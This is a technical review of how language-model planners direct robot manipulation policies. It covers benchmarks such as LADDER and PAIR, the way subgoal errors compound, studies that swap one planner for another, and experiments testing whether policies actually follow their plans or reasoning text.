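In *LADDER*, the visual check reduced the share of subgoals abandoned too early from about a third to 3.4%, but it raised task success only from 21.7% to 25.0%.

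The small improvement makes sense because the researchers attributed each loss to the decision that made it final. If the policy fails to pick up a carrot and the system moves on, the loss counts as a switching error, even though the policy failed first. Advancing early matters most when another attempt would have worked, but with the check, the policy often fails again when it retries and runs out of time. On average, 22% of subgoals were then never issued.

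The checker also made mistakes. When it judged a subgoal complete, it was right 88.6% of the time, but it recognized only 61.8% of completed subgoals. After a miss, the system keeps sending the policy the instruction to place an object that is already in place. This wastes time, and the policy may pick the object up again. On the tasks with π0.5, the success rate was slightly lower with the check (25.6%) than without it (28.1%), though the difference could be due to chance.

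*HeLM* (2026) keeps a written record of completed steps for tasks that depend on memory. Wrong detections caused 64.1% of its failures. In most of these, the system recorded events that had not happened, and it could not correct the record afterwards. Poor physical execution caused 31.2% of failures, and steps in the wrong order caused only 4.7%.

Chen, Hadfield and colleagues found a similar pattern when they audited four vision-language models over 90 episodes each. Misjudging whether a subgoal was complete accounted for more than 67% of the models' errors, while no model made more than nine planning errors. Their full system can also interrupt the policy, reword its subgoal or switch to a scripted grasp. It recovered in 54% of the episodes where it picked the wrong object, chose the wrong target or got stuck, compared with 13% for π0.5 alone.

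On the paper's own 126 tasks, overall success rose from 12.6% with π0.5 to 41.8% with the full system. A version that could steer the policy only with words reached 35.0%, so most of the gain didn't need the full system's extra tools. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the initial plan, because the words-only version also monitored progress and revised its subgoals.

A system can also check a plan before the robot moves. *Verify2Act* (2026) simulates each candidate plan with a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change. The system never executed an incorrect plan, while the comparison methods did in 5–7% of episodes. But the check depends on the quality of the predictions. With another world model, the system could not verify 38% of plans in time and ran them anyway. Those plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for the verified ones, so passing the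 check was little indication that a plan would succeed.

### Compounding over five subgoals

If each subgoal succeeds independently with probability $p$, a task with $n$ subgoals succeeds with probability $p^n$. The system with generated subgoals and visual checks completed 80.2% of one-subgoal tasks, so for five subgoals the formula predicts

$$0.802^5 \approx 0.33$$

The measured rate was 8.3%, which implies that each subgoal succeeded about 61% of the time on average, even when all the earlier ones had worked. A step in a long task therefore seems harder than the same kind of step on its own.

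Results from *LADDER*'s other systems help to explain why. The rates below combine 96 episodes with one subgoal and 216 with five.

| System | One subgoal | Predicted for five | Measured for five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, generated subgoals and visual checks | 80.2% | 33% | 8.3% |
| Learned policy, correct subgoals and perfect detection | 80.2% | 33% | 11.1% |
| PSP-Agent | 80.2% | 33% | 27.3% |
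| GPT-Policy | 89.6% | 58% | 51.9% |

PSP-Agent and GPT-Policy control the arm through movement tools, and both came close to the prediction. All four systems ran the same tasks, so the greater difficulty of the longer tasks can't explain most of the learned policy's shortfall. Planning errors can't explain most of it either, because correct subgoals raised the rate by less than three points.

The learned policy probably performs poorly in crowded scenes. Longer tasks put more objects on the table, and the researchers observed the policy moving aimlessly while reaching for its target. On the tasks with π0.5, 90.8% of the objects that learned policies misplaced landed in the wrong container. That looks more like an error in interpreting the command than in controlling the movement. For PSP-Agent, which uses a vision-language model to locate each object, the figure was 13.3%.

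Subgoals also affect each other because retries use up time that later subgoals need, and because a robot can undo an earlier success, for example by knocking a finished object off its plate. Extra time would help little, however, since half of the failed episodes completed no new subgoals after the first 28% of their time budget. A robot can also complete every subgoal and still fail by breaking a rule about order, which accounted for 32.3% of failures on tasks with a required order.

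### Planning with movement tools

GPT-Policy, introduced in *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2026), had the highest success rate in *LADDER*, at 62.0%. Its model, GPT-6 Astra, chooses one tool call at a time, such as moving the gripper to a position or closing it, instead of writing a full plan in advance. Ordinary control software calculates the joint movements, carries them out, and returns a new image and a report before the model chooses its next call.

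PSP-Agent, which *LADDER* introduces, came second with 40.1%. Gemini 3.7 Flash writes a list of subgoals, and the system first tries a ready-made pick-and-place tool. If that fails, the model receives the reason and can choose a different grasp, push the object or write code. PSP-Agent uses the same model as the learned-policy systems, so a stronger planner doesn't explain its lead over them. GPT-Policy's lead over PSP-Agent may come partly from using a different model, GPT-6 Astra, although that model scored slightly lower than Gemini on offline planning.

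Both systems had an advantage in simulation because they received exact depth, the distance from the camera to each visible point, while the learned policies worked from ordinary images. Exact depth wasn't enough by itself. CaP-X, which writes programs, also had it but completed only 25.0% of episodes. TiPToP, which plans every movement in advance with a geometric planner, completed 9.4%, partly because its planner found no plan for about half of the subgoals.

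On real robots, PSP-Agent relied on estimated depth and still did well. With a WidowX arm, it completed 76.2% of tasks with several subgoals, compared with 31.0% for the learned policy with visual checks. With a Franka arm, the figures were 75.0% and 58.3%, but PSP-Agent had about twice as much time on one of the three tasks. The 75.0% also leaves out an earlier run of that task in which PSP-Agent failed all 12 attempts. Using that run instead would lower its rate to 66.7%.

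GPT-Policy, which had the best simulated result, cost up to $4.02 per episode in model fees, compared with $0.13 for PSP-Agent and $0.045 for the learned policy with visual checks. Each successful episode cost up to $6.49 with GPT-Policy and $0.33 with PSP-Agent.

*LADDER* also pauses the simulation while a model computes, which hides long delays. In Cheng and colleagues' own trials on real robots, GPT-Policy averaged 24.6 minutes per attempt at picking up a towel or a notebook, and failed all three attempts with each object. When given a video of a person doing the task, it succeeded in two of three attempts with each object, taking 16 to 19 minutes on average.

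### Removing the arm from the test

*Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes a test that removes errors in execution but not in planning. GPT-6 Astra chose which objects to move and where, and the simulator moved them directly along the chosen path. The objects still stopped at collisions and fell under gravity. The test used 210 episodes across 42 tasks.

| Control method | All tasks | Precision tasks |
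|---|---|---|
| Simulator moves the objects | 76.2% | 65.0% |
| Standard arm interface | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| Auriga's arm interface | 59.2% | 50.0% |

The model's decisions were usually good enough to complete the task, but the arm often missed a grasp by a few millimetres or hit the rim of a container. Auriga shows the model a preview of each path before the arm moves. It stops the arm if the measured position strays too far from the target, then returns the error so that the model can try again from where the arm stopped. These checks recovered about two-thirds of the loss, but the standard interface also ran with a lower reasoning setting, which may explain part of the improvement.

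Even without an arm, 23.8% of episodes failed. The model had to choose exact positions from camera images, so some of these failures may come from misjudged distances rather than a wrong sequence of steps. The 76.2% success rate therefore reflects all of the model's decisions and isn't directly comparable with *LADDER*'s 93.1% for lists of subgoals.

### Instructions that nearly contain the plan

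*LADDER*'s planning score is high in large part because its instructions name each object to be moved, except in the tasks that exclude certain objects. Splitting "put the carrot and the spoon on the plate" into two subgoals takes little knowledge of the world. An instruction like "Clear up after breakfast" would require the model to decide which objects to move and where they belong.

The benchmark also contains only pick-and-place tasks, with no drawers to open or objects to push or slide. Its subgoals seldom depend on one another, except when a task moves an object through several places. The benchmark therefore rarely tests for omitted preconditions or conflicting steps, which *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* warns can make a list of individually valid subgoals fail.

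Other tests differ on how much planning matters. Planning errors were still rare in the audit by Chen, Hadfield and colleagues, even though their benchmark includes instructions that require inference, memory or outside knowledge. But Wang and colleagues found that planning was one of the three main causes of failure when their mobile robot did long tasks. Robots that do such tasks have more to gain from a better planner than *LADDER*'s 4.5-point gap suggests.

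## Replacing the planner while keeping the policy

If two planners alternate in directing the same policy on the same tasks, any lasting difference in success comes from the planners. The formula for comparing plan formats split the gap in success into shares due to the planner and the policy. The policy's share is zero here because the policy and the format stay fixed.

A performance gap near zero between two planners is harder to interpret than a large one, because the policy may do equally well with any plan. Xie and colleagues found that the plan's target positions hardly mattered in one baseline, which would therefore make a good planner and a bad one look alike. A policy that fails with every plan would do the same. A planner can also score higher because its commands are worded like those in the policy's training data, so the gap reflects the planner's fit with one policy as well as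 its ability to plan the task.

### Seven ways to direct π0.5

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) compares seven ways of directing the VLA it is named after. The VLA has a built-in planner. A single network first writes a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces movements for it. The movements depend on the subtask, the camera images and the robot's joint positions, but not directly on the overall instruction, so another planner can take over by supplying the subtask.

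The tests used real two-armed robots on wheels, in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. The tasks were to put dishes in a sink, put an item in a drawer, put laundry in a basket and make a bed. Each version had ten trials per task and earned points for each stage. In the drawer task, for example, the stages were picking up the item, opening the drawer, putting the item in and closing the drawer, worth one point each.

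| Source of the subtasks | Result |
|---|---|
| π0.5's own planner | best of all |
| An expert human | below π0.5's own planner |
| None at run time, but subtasks in training | second-best model |
| None at run time and none in training | significantly worse |
| π0.5's planner, trained without web data | significantly worse |
| π0.5's planner, trained without verbal instructions | significantly worse |
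| GPT-4 | worst |

Black and colleagues published these scores as a bar chart without percentages, so the order is clearer than the size of the gaps. GPT-4 had to choose from a list of the most common subtask labels. GPT-4 came last, but it dates from 2023, so its result is weak evidence about current models.

Black and colleagues included the human as an upper bound, yet the trained planner scored higher, and they don't explain why. In comparing the planner with GPT-4 on the drawer and sink tasks, they note that it had learned strategies that help the policy succeed. These may also have helped it outperform the human. Some of its training data came from experts who steered the robot in real time by choosing subtasks for a trained policy. These verbal instructions made up only about 11% of the planning examples for mobile robots, but performance dropped significantly without them. The planner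 also used the vocabulary of the policy's training labels and probably reacted faster than a person. The difference may also be partly due to chance, since each score averages only about 40 trials.

The model that generated no subtasks at run time received the overall instruction directly, but during training it had learned to name the next subtask from the same images. The same network produces the movements, so what it learned about the order of steps can presumably shape the movements even when it generates no subtasks. This fits Gao and colleagues' results on LIBERO-Long, where planning helped even when used only during training.

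A "no planner" baseline is hard to interpret because a policy trained on subtasks has already learned some planning. A policy trained without subtasks has different weights as well as no planner, so its lower score can't be attributed to the missing planner alone.

### A human planner with harder instructions

Two months earlier, the same company had run a similar swap with π0 and much less explicit requests. Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025), in *Hi Robot*, had robots clear tables, make sandwiches and collect groceries. Users asked for a vegetarian sandwich while mentioning an allergy to pickles, or told the robot partway through to leave an object alone. In one condition, an expert typed the commands that seemed most likely to work. An evaluator who did not know which planner was running scored 20 trials per task for each method. Physical Intelligence's *Teaching Robots to Listen and Think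 Harder* (2025) gives these averages:

| Planner | Commands that fit the request | Objects correctly placed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 64% |
| Planner trained for the robot | 76% | 81% |
| Expert human | 100% | 89% |

(With no planner, the evaluator judged what the robot seemed to be trying to do.)

Shi and colleagues conclude that failures come more from reasoning than from physical execution. That is right for GPT-4o, because replacing it with a person recovered 25 of the 36 points it lost. It is less clearly right for the trained planner. Replacing that planner with a person recovered only 8 of its 19 lost points, so the policy seems to have become the larger source of loss once the planner was decent.

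GPT-4o's row also shows that a policy can place many objects correctly despite poor commands. On the sandwich task, only 13% of GPT-4o's commands fitted the request, and one told the robot to pick up a "bermuda triangle", yet 56% of the objects ended up in the right place. When the commands were poor, π0 often reverted to behavior from its training, such as adding almost every ingredient, which partly overlaps with what the user wanted. The difference in plan quality was much larger than the difference in results.

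The human beat the trained planner here but not in the π0.5 study, possibly because the requests differed. People are very good at working out what "that's not trash" refers to. "Place the dishes in the sink" needs little interpretation, so knowing the policy's quirks matters more. But the two studies also used different policies and tasks.

### Planner size, reasoning and information

Hu and colleagues ran far more trials than either of these studies did, mostly with a simulated two-armed robot. Short tasks involved one object, and long tasks involved two or three. Reasoning tasks described objects indirectly, as in "Put the sourest fruit in the bowl". Each category had five tasks with 200 trials per task, so every percentage below comes from 1,000 trials and has a standard error of roughly 1 to 1.5 points. In the standard set-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a three-billion-parameter policy a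 new command every eight seconds. The researchers then varied one part of this set-up at a time.

They first changed the planner's size and whether it could "think", which means generating hidden reasoning before it answers.

| Planner | Short | Long | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 70.5% | 48.7% | 58.5% |
| Flash-Lite, thinking | 74.4% | 58.2% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.6% | 47.0% | 71.8% |
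| Flash, thinking | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 70.1% | 53.1% | 74.4% |

With thinking turned on, the smallest model did about as well as the largest, and better on long tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that a small model knows enough for these tasks, and that size might matter with something unfamiliar, such as a new coffee machine.

Thinking raised Flash-Lite's success by almost 17 points on reasoning tasks, where it had done poorly with indirect instructions. Flash gained less than a point on these tasks, which could be chance. Both models clearly improved on long tasks.

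What the planner knew about the scene mattered about as much:

| Information given to the planner | Short | Long | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images | 67.6% | 38.8% | 69.2% |
| Images and a written description | 67.9% | 35.7% | 62.8% |
| The same, using boxes drawn around objects | 73.9% | 47.9% | 68.5% |
| The same, using data on which objects touch | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |

A model wrote each description. Descriptions based on the images alone worsened performance on reasoning tasks, presumably because any mistakes in them misled the planner. Boxes helped on short and long tasks and needed no extra sensors, since a model drew them too. The simulator provided the contact data, which shows things that are hard to judge from a picture, such as whether the gripper is holding the banana.

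Hu and colleagues also tested two kinds of memory. Giving the planner one, three or five past steps, or the whole episode, made little difference. To test the second kind, they had the robot first run ten episodes of the same task, and a model condensed them into a few notes on which commands the policy could carry out. With these notes, success on reasoning tasks rose from 72.6% to 80.3%, and on short tasks from 75.8% to 79.5%.

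The notes' apparent gain on long tasks, from 52.4% to 60.0%, is doubtful. The standard set-up, with three steps of memory, scores 52.4% in most of the study's tables but 58.2% in the table on memory length. The planner with a single step of memory reached 59.9% without notes. Either the notes added almost nothing on long tasks or one of the figures is an error.

### The policy has to stay steerable

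Changing the policy while keeping the same planner had larger effects. A one-billion-parameter policy completed 41.3% of long tasks, compared with 52.4% for the standard one. Hu and colleagues then trained the smaller policy further on demonstrations from the simulator used in the tests. Its success rate on long tasks fell to 7.5%, even though the extra training should have helped. On short tasks it fell much less, from 63.4% to 54.6%.

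They attribute the collapse to narrow training, which tends to make a policy less responsive when a familiar instruction is reworded. A planner constantly rewords instructions, and may write "grasp the yellow fruit" where the demonstrations had "pick up the banana". On a long task, the policy has to understand several such commands in a row.

A replication of the main comparisons used Alibaba's Qwen3-VL planners, the π0.5 policy and three tasks adapted from LIBERO. One task called for "the condiment you would put on a hot dog" and then the drink to pour over cereal. Planners with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters succeeded 76.0%, 70.7% and 73.3% of the time. The standard errors were about 3.6 points, so these results are indistinguishable. Training π0.5 further on a single instruction cut success from 73.3% to 32.0%. The findings on planner size and steerable policies therefore hold for at least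 two families of models.

The policy alone succeeded on about 25% of long tasks in the main simulator. Adding a simple planner, which had no thinking, memory or scene description and used a fixed timer, raised this to 41%, and combining the best choices raised it to 67.1%. The best version relied on simulator data to describe scenes and detect when a command was complete, but a version without that data also did well on a real robot. Over five trials, it put 12 of 15 fruits on plates of the matching colour, compared with 9 for the simple planner and 3 for the policy alone.

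### A controller that rarely fails

To test whether planners matter less as policies improve, Hu and colleagues replaced the learned policy with a script that reads object positions from the simulator. The script carries out almost any short command perfectly if its software finds a verb and nouns it recognizes. Otherwise, the robot does nothing.

On a set of long, difficult tasks, the full system succeeded about 95% of the time. Hu and colleagues then removed the scene description, removed the memory, or switched to the naive arrangement. These changes could reduce success to nearly zero, even though the low-level policy was as capable as before.

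The fall probably exaggerates how bad the plans were. A learned policy that receives an odd phrase still produces some movement, which may be useful. The script does nothing, and a planner without memory may then repeat the same useless command. Some of the fall may therefore come from wording the script doesn't recognize rather than from wrong steps. The test also assumes a policy that follows short commands very well but can't follow long ones. As Hu and colleagues point out, a policy that could do any task directly would hardly need a planner.

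Suppose a task has five steps, the planner gives the correct command for each with probability $q$, and the policy carries out a correct command with probability $r$. If errors are independent and any error makes the task fail, the task succeeds with probability $(qr)^5$.

| | Planner right 90% of the time | Planner right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Policy succeeds 60% of the time | 4.6% | 7.4% |
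| Policy succeeds 99% of the time | 56% | 90% |

The same improvement in planning is worth 3 points with the weak policy and 34 with the strong one.

### When execution hides the planner

*PAIR* (Pyo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a household benchmark from November 2026, shows this pattern. Its 40 simulated tasks are based on requests that people said they would make of a home robot, such as washing a shirt. The demonstrations averaged about ten subtasks, and the robot could operate appliances by hand or through their software. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia, on 340 demonstrations. Neither model completed any of the 120 test episodes, with or without a planner.

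They then replaced the planner and the policy, one at a time, with an oracle on 40 episodes. The figures are the average share of the plan that the robot completed before its first unfinished step, in the setting where the planner could also use the appliances' software.

| | π0.5 moves the robot | Every physical step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B plans | 9–10% | 34.1% |
| Correct plan | 24.2% | 100% |

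Correcting Qwen's plan added about 15 points when π0.5 moved the robot and 66 points when every movement worked. Most of the 15 points came from correct software calls, which don't involve the arm. Without access to the software, π0.5 completed 6.3% of the plan with correct subtasks and 6.6% with Qwen's. Someone who ran only that comparison would conclude that planning didn't matter, but Qwen completed barely a third of the plan even when every movement worked.

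Part of the problem was how the planner and policy were connected. Every five seconds, Qwen could issue a new subtask or let the current one continue, and it never selected the option to continue. More than 80% of the subtasks it replaced had run for only five seconds, while the policies on their own typically took 22 to 24 seconds to pick up an object.

With perfect execution, progress depended heavily on the planner, ranging from 9.8% with InternVL3.5-4B to 57.3% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Model size may have mattered here, although it made no difference in Hu and colleagues' tests. Qwen's 4-billion-parameter model reached 25.0%, and its 8-billion-parameter model reached 34.1%. Pyo and colleagues call planning and execution "complementary bottlenecks", which seems fair, though policies trained on more demonstrations would probably have narrowed the gap in execution.

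The benefit of adding a planner also depends on how much the instruction leaves unsaid. In Hu and colleagues' short tasks, which name the object and its destination, a naive planner made no difference. In their reasoning tasks, it raised success from 50.9% to 66.5%, even though most of these also involved moving just one object. Correct subgoals probably added so little in *LADDER* because the instructions were explicit and execution was unreliable.

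Planners differ most when execution is reliable and the necessary information is hard to get. RoboMME, a set of 16 simulated tasks that depend on memory, meets both conditions. For example, a robot may have to remember which container hides a green cube after the containers have swapped places. In one version, the planner picks a skill and a point in the image, and an oracle with access to the simulator carries out the action. Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra in this version and compared it with earlier results in *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*

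| Planner | Success |
|---|---|
| People | 90.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 27.9% |

Some of GPT-6 Astra's failures came from its prompts and video input. It received one video frame for every 1.5 seconds of simulated time, too few to follow a quick swap. One prompt also contained the false claim that the gripper reopens after pressing a button, so the model kept pressing. When Jedlicki and colleagues supplied ten times as many frames on five tasks and corrected that prompt, success rose to 92.3%. This is slightly above the human score, though they tried out the denser frames directly on the test episodes. The same changes raised GPT-4o's success only from 30.8% to 31.9% in their own runs, which could be due to chance.

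## Altering the plan to see whether the robot follows it

A robot can receive a correct plan and complete the task without using the plan, because its policy may have learned to rely on the images and the instruction instead.

A direct test is to change only the plan. Suppose the last row of the drawer plan becomes "push the drawer shut". If the arm still pulls, given the same images and random noise, that row had no effect on the movement. Researchers have run such tests by erasing part of a plan and by replacing it with something wrong, and the two methods don't always produce the same result.

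### Erasing the targets in a plan

Xie and colleagues ran the most careful test of this kind. In their system, a vision-language model adapted from π0.5 writes a plan of up to seven waypoints rather than prose. Each waypoint contains a target position for the arm, a command to open or close the gripper, and the number of movements to make on the way. A smaller action network turns each waypoint into movements, and it also receives the images and the instruction.

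This network starts from random noise and refines it into a movement, so the same inputs produce slightly different movements each time. Xie and colleagues use that variation as a yardstick. If $\pi(q;\epsilon)$ is the movement for target $q$ and noise $\epsilon$, the sensitivity to a change $\delta$ in the target is

$$S(\delta) = \frac{\operatorname{median}\,\lVert \pi(q+\delta;\epsilon) - \pi(q;\epsilon)\rVert}{\operatorname{median}\,\lVert \pi(q;\epsilon') - \pi(q;\epsilon)\rVert}$$

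where $\epsilon'$ is a fresh draw of noise. At 100%, altering the target changes the movement as much as redrawing the noise does.

Their other measure, utility, is the loss of task success when the targets are missing:

$$U = \text{SR}(P) - \text{SR}(\tilde{P})$$

Here SR is the success rate, $P$ is the plan as written, and $\tilde{P}$ is the same plan with each target replaced by the arm's position at the start of the target's segment. The gripper commands and timing stay the same, so the test covers only the spatial part of the plan.

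They measured sensitivity on 64 fixed segments and success over 500 episodes of LIBERO's long tasks.

| Version of the action network | Success with the plan intact | Success with targets erased | Sensitivity to the target | Response to the image, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 91.0% | 91.0% | 0.6% | 100% |
| Target sent to every layer | 15% | 1% | 348% | 27% |
| The same, with safeguards | 96.2% | 88.8% | 42.6% | 82% |

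The baseline did respond to its other inputs. Swapping the main camera image changed the movement by 281% of the noise yardstick, and swapping the instruction changed it by 158%. Adding four steps to a waypoint's duration changed it by 19%, so the baseline used the plan's timing a little, but it hardly used the plan's targets.

These nearly useless targets were also slow to produce. On a real two-armed robot, the original planner took 1.09 seconds to generate a plan, while each request produced only about half a second of motion, so the arms stood still 71% of the time. Generating a whole waypoint at once, instead of one token at a time, cut the delay to 0.125 seconds but didn't make the network use the targets.

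### Making the network use the targets

Giving the target a stronger connection, the obvious remedy, can make the robot fail. In the table's middle row, Xie and colleagues sent the target to every layer of the action network as a displacement from the arm's current position, and success collapsed. In the training data, that displacement is almost exactly the sum of the demonstrated movements, so the network could fit the data by dividing the displacement into steps, without using information about the scene. The robot failed even though the network was extremely sensitive to the target, so high sensitivity can't by itself count as success.

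The version that worked keeps the stronger connection but makes the target less reliable during training. Xie and colleagues add random errors to the targets while leaving the demonstrated movements unchanged, so the network has to check the target against the images. They also hide the target in 15% of the examples. They turn off the extra connection during the last stage of refinement so that fine adjustments depend mainly on the images.

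Erasing the targets now lowers task completion by 7.4 points. "Erasing" is a slightly misleading name, because a target equal to the current position amounts to an instruction to stay put. A robot given this instruction at every waypoint still completed 88.8% of the tasks, so it often did not follow the instruction.

That 88.8% is below the baseline's 91.0%, but the difference could be chance. The result still suggests that the improvement to 96.2% depended on the targets, because a generally better action network should have stayed somewhat ahead of the baseline without them. However, Xie and colleagues trained each version only once. On the real robot, the new version completed 51 of 60 trials and the version without the fix completed 46, a difference that could also be chance.

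### Blank text and random text

In *DeepThinkVLA*, Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model to write a short passage before each burst of ten movements. The passage mostly locates the relevant objects and states the next subgoal, so it works like a one-step plan that the model keeps renewing. They tested the robot on the four groups of tasks in LIBERO with the model's own text, with blank placeholders, and with random text.

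| Text before the action | Object | Spatial | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 99.0% | 97.2% | 96.8% | 94.2% | 96.8% |
| Blank placeholders | 99.0% | 97.2% | 96.0% | 93.6% | 96.5% |
| Random | 97.8% | 94.4% | 60.2% | 87.8% | 85.1% |

Yin and colleagues argue that the policy uses the text when there is some and otherwise falls back on what it learned to do from the images. With only the blank test, the model would have seemed to ignore its text. The Goal column fits their explanation. Its ten tasks share one scene, so the images can't show which task the robot should do, and misleading text hurts performance most there.

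Random text is unlike anything in training, though, so it might disrupt the network even if the policy ignores the plan's meaning. A fluent passage with the wrong subgoal would better test whether the policy follows that meaning.

Yin and colleagues also restricted the robot's joints, so that familiar subgoals required unfamiliar movements. Blanking the text had a larger effect here, lowering success from 72.6% to 68.8% in the model they had trained further by reinforcement learning, with a reward for completing the task. They argue that this training connects the text to the actions, and that text learned from demonstrations alone is "fake reasoning". Their evidence is that the model without reinforcement learning lost 32.0 points under the restriction, about as much as an older model that writes no text (31.6 points).

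Reinforcement learning made the robot better at the restricted tasks, but the blanking test casts doubt on whether it made the text more influential. In the model without reinforcement learning, blank text lowered success from 64.8% to 60.5%, a loss at least as large as in the model with it.

Much of the text's value seems to come from training. Yin and colleagues trained one version without reasoning text but with the same reinforcement learning, and it reached 93.8% on ordinary LIBERO. The version trained with text reached 97.0% when it wrote its reasoning and 96.5% when the text was blank. Most of the 3.2-point benefit therefore remained when the robot had no text to follow.

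### When the answer repeats the text

In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a far stronger effect in a driving model that describes the scene, reasons about it, and then gives an answer. The answer is a direction in one task, such as "turn right" in an underground car park, and a path of five points in the other. They either replaced the model's reasoning with a fixed passage that didn't match the scene, or kept the reasoning and reversed its directions. The score for the first task is F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of right answers it found.

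| Reasoning before the answer | Direction score (F1) | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 72.1% | 1.83 m |
| A fixed, mismatched passage | 11.8% | 2.00 m |
| The model's own, with directions reversed | 16.8% | 1.88 m |

Lin and colleagues conclude that reasoning strongly controls a decision when the reasoning comes first. This is clearly true for directions, but the control may be quite shallow. The mismatched passage ended with "Navigation decision: turn right", and the answer after it was about three tokens long. A model that only copied the last direction in the passage would produce the same collapse.

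The reversed version doesn't rule out copying, because the answer repeats the words they reversed. They say it does, because the description of the scene stayed intact. Reversing the road sign in the description while leaving the conclusion alone would have separated the two explanations.

The path is harder to copy because the reasoning doesn't contain its coordinates, and reversing the directions in the reasoning barely changed the path error. Reversal was a weaker test here, though, because some of the path reasoning contained no directions to reverse. Replacing the reasoning with padding also affected paths less, lowering the log-probability of the correct answer by only 0.09, compared with 1.81 for directions. Like path coordinates, a robot arm's movements are numbers that its text doesn't contain, so the path result is probably the better guide to manipulation.

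In their manipulation test, Lin and colleagues changed the order of reasoning and action rather than the text itself. OpenVLA completed 67.1% of LIBERO-90 trials when it reasoned before acting and 69.2% when it acted and then explained. Both versions beat the 62.0% baseline without reasoning. Because text that follows an action can't affect it, this again suggests that training on the text helps. The size of the gain is uncertain, however, because the baseline appears to come from an earlier publication and Lin and colleagues left out episodes in which the robot never moved.

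### Reasoning that only matches the action

It is easier to check whether the text matches the action, but Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* why a match isn't enough. A policy can compute its action directly from the image and write a matching explanation alongside. They call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. A match is necessary for faithfulness, but their strict definition also requires that overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" produce a right turn.

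In Yin and colleagues' study, over 99% of the generated passages passed basic checks for mentioning relevant objects and a suitable kind of action, but blanking the text hardly affected performance on ordinary tasks.

Foutter and colleagues trained a critic to judge whether the scene, the reasoning steps and the driving path agree, and used its judgments as a reward. On German roads, 61.4% of outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. The average path error was slightly higher, at 4.32 m against 4.17 m.

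To test cause and effect, one study edited hazards such as fires and fallen cyclists into 66 driving scenes. Its model's path responded appropriately in 31.8% of scenes, but the path and reasoning responded together in only 7.6%. In most of the scenes where the car reacted, the text didn't account for the reaction. The study correctly describes the 7.6% as 1.6 times the best existing model's rate, but the difference is only two scenes (five compared with three).

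This test also changes the image instead of the text. A cyclist in the road can alter the reasoning and the path separately, so even perfect agreement between them wouldn't prove that one caused the other.

### Changing the words of an instruction

In most systems with a separate planner, the plan reaches the policy as a short instruction, so it helps to know which words the policy responds to. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) examined this inside π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and altered the instruction by using synonyms or more general words, reversing directions, naming objects that weren't there, or deleting it.

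They then used activation patching, in which they ran the network on the altered instruction, restored the internal signals from the original instruction at one layer, and measured how much the error in the predicted movement changed. A large change means the layer carries information from the instruction that matters for the movement.

Both models reacted most strongly to reversed directions, strongly to missing instructions, and much less to instructions that named absent objects. In GR00T, naming an object that wasn't in the scene had almost the same effect as using a synonym for the right one. If this also holds for plans, a policy may continue as usual when a step names the wrong object but change course when a step says "left" instead of "right".

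The robot never moved in this study, and Wulff and Cangelosi scored every prediction against the original demonstration. Their results therefore show that words influence the predicted movement, but not that the models understand them. They also relied partly on a faster approximation of patching, which correlated closely with the exact method for GR00T (0.95) but not for π0.5 (0.09). For π0.5, the two methods gave opposite signs for the effect of reversed directions, so its layer-by-layer results are uncertain.

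Both models had also been fine-tuned on the same ten tasks, and such narrow training made policies less steerable in Hu and colleagues' tests. According to Wulff and Cangelosi, Grant and colleagues had earlier found that fine-tuned policies behave almost identically without an instruction if they receive the right visual signals. The two findings are compatible, because a word can shift the predicted movement without changing whether the task succeeds.

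### The price of following a plan

A policy that ignores its plan is immune to bad plans and gains nothing from good ones. A policy that follows its plan gains from the good ones but passes on the errors. Let $v$ be the success rate of a policy that ignores plans, and let $g$ and $b$ be the success rates of a policy that follows them when the plan is good and when it is bad. If a share $q$ of the plans are good, following them pays when

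$$q\,g + (1-q)\,b > v, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{v-b}{g-b}$$

For Xie and colleagues' waypoints, $v$ is 91.0%, $g$ is 96.2% and $b$ is 88.8%, so following the plans helps if at least 30% of them are good. For Yin and colleagues' text on ordinary LIBERO tasks, taking the blank-text result as $v$, the same figures are 96.5%, 96.8% and 85.1%, and the threshold is 97%. Both thresholds are rough, because random text is probably worse than a typical planning mistake, an order to stay put may be milder than a typical mistake, and the "good" plans already include whatever errors the planner normally makes. Still, if a policy does nearly as well without a plan as with a good one, following plans helps only when the planner is almost always right.

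The same logic may explain why reasoning helped some of the driving models and hurt others. When the models in Lin and colleagues' study reasoned first, the weakest improved from 63.7% to 68.9% on directions, while the strongest fell from 73.5% to 72.1%. The strongest reached 73.9% with more concise reasoning, so the quality of the text mattered too.

Some researchers remove the reasoning text when the robot runs because of errors in it. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) found that a model that writes its reasoning before its actions got worse as its training data grew to include more automatically labelled reasoning. With the largest mixture, success fell by 2.2 to 3.6 points across the VLABench benchmark's tracks. The study attributes the decline to mistakes in the reasoning that carry over into the actions.

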